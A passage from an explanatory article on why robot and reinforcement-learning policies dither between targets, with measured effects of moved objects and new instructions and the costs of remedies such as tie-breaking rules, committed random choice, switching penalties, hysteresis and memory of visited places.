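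A new instruction makes the old plan wrong, so progress already made on that plan becomes a handicap. Moving an object should have a similar effect. The near-zero result does not prove that commitment was harmless, because progress made before the move may have offset the harm from reacting slowly. However, some evidence suggests that slow reaction was not the main problem. After the target block moved, the arm usually turned towards its new position within a few steps, and it passed through the old position in only 27 of 150 failures.

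The change also made a policy 5.0 to 16.8 percentage points less likely to complete the next instruction, counting only cases where it completed the affected instruction both with and without the change. This drop was about as large when the change was present from the start, so it probably comes from working in a changed scene rather than from continuing to follow an old plan.

### What each remedy costs

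The simplest remedy is a fixed rule for ties, such as "go left if the scores are equal". It loses no reward in the corridor, but trained networks seldom produce exact ties. Extending the rule to near-ties, as in "go left unless right leads by 0.025", only moves the boundary to where right leads by 0.025, and noise can flip the choice there instead. Hysteresis avoids this because its threshold depends on what the agent chose before. A fixed rule also has a hidden bias, so a hundred robots that start midway between two charging points would all queue at the same one.

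Choosing once at random and keeping that choice would divide those robots about evenly. It can also be much faster than choosing at random repeatedly. At a temperature of 0.1, the softmax agent in the corridor took 18.8 steps on average from cell 5. If it kept its first choice, it would take 5. From cell 4, it would choose the longer route 45 percent of the time, which adds two steps, and would take 4.9 steps on average. But if someone removes the reward it has chosen, an agent that never reconsiders walks to an empty end of the corridor and stays there. To avoid this, it needs a condition for giving up, which requires another threshold.

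A penalty for switching can stop the flipping. If the agent subtracts a penalty c from the score of every alternative to its current target at the moment of choice, it gets hysteresis with a margin of c, but loses a little when it stays with a slightly worse target. Adding the penalty to the reward during training is riskier, as the intersection task showed, because it changes what the agent learns to do. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking*, limit this risk by leaving the original policy fixed. They store its recent chunks and train a small network to pick, at every step, which chunk the next action should come from. An optional penalty discourages actions that differ from the natural continuation of the last one. The robot can then respond to a new observation at any step, but the small network needs its own reinforcement learning.

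None of these remedies would have helped the walking robot that kept returning to the trail with the parked car. Holding its target for longer would only have kept it at the car. It needed to remember past events as well as its current choice.

Lazzati and colleagues report that policies conditioned on many past observations usually perform very poorly, which they attribute to the amount of data these policies need. In Kang and colleagues' two-obstacle example, a policy that received its past actions did keep to one side, but small errors accumulated in that record and it drifted off course. It also always passed both obstacles on the same side, so it could no longer combine a high route past one with a low route past the other. A map of visited places is a simpler record, but WildOS kept one and still sometimes walked back and forth between distant frontiers. A robot in such terrain may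 need both a map to rule out options that have failed and a margin to keep it on one of those that remain.
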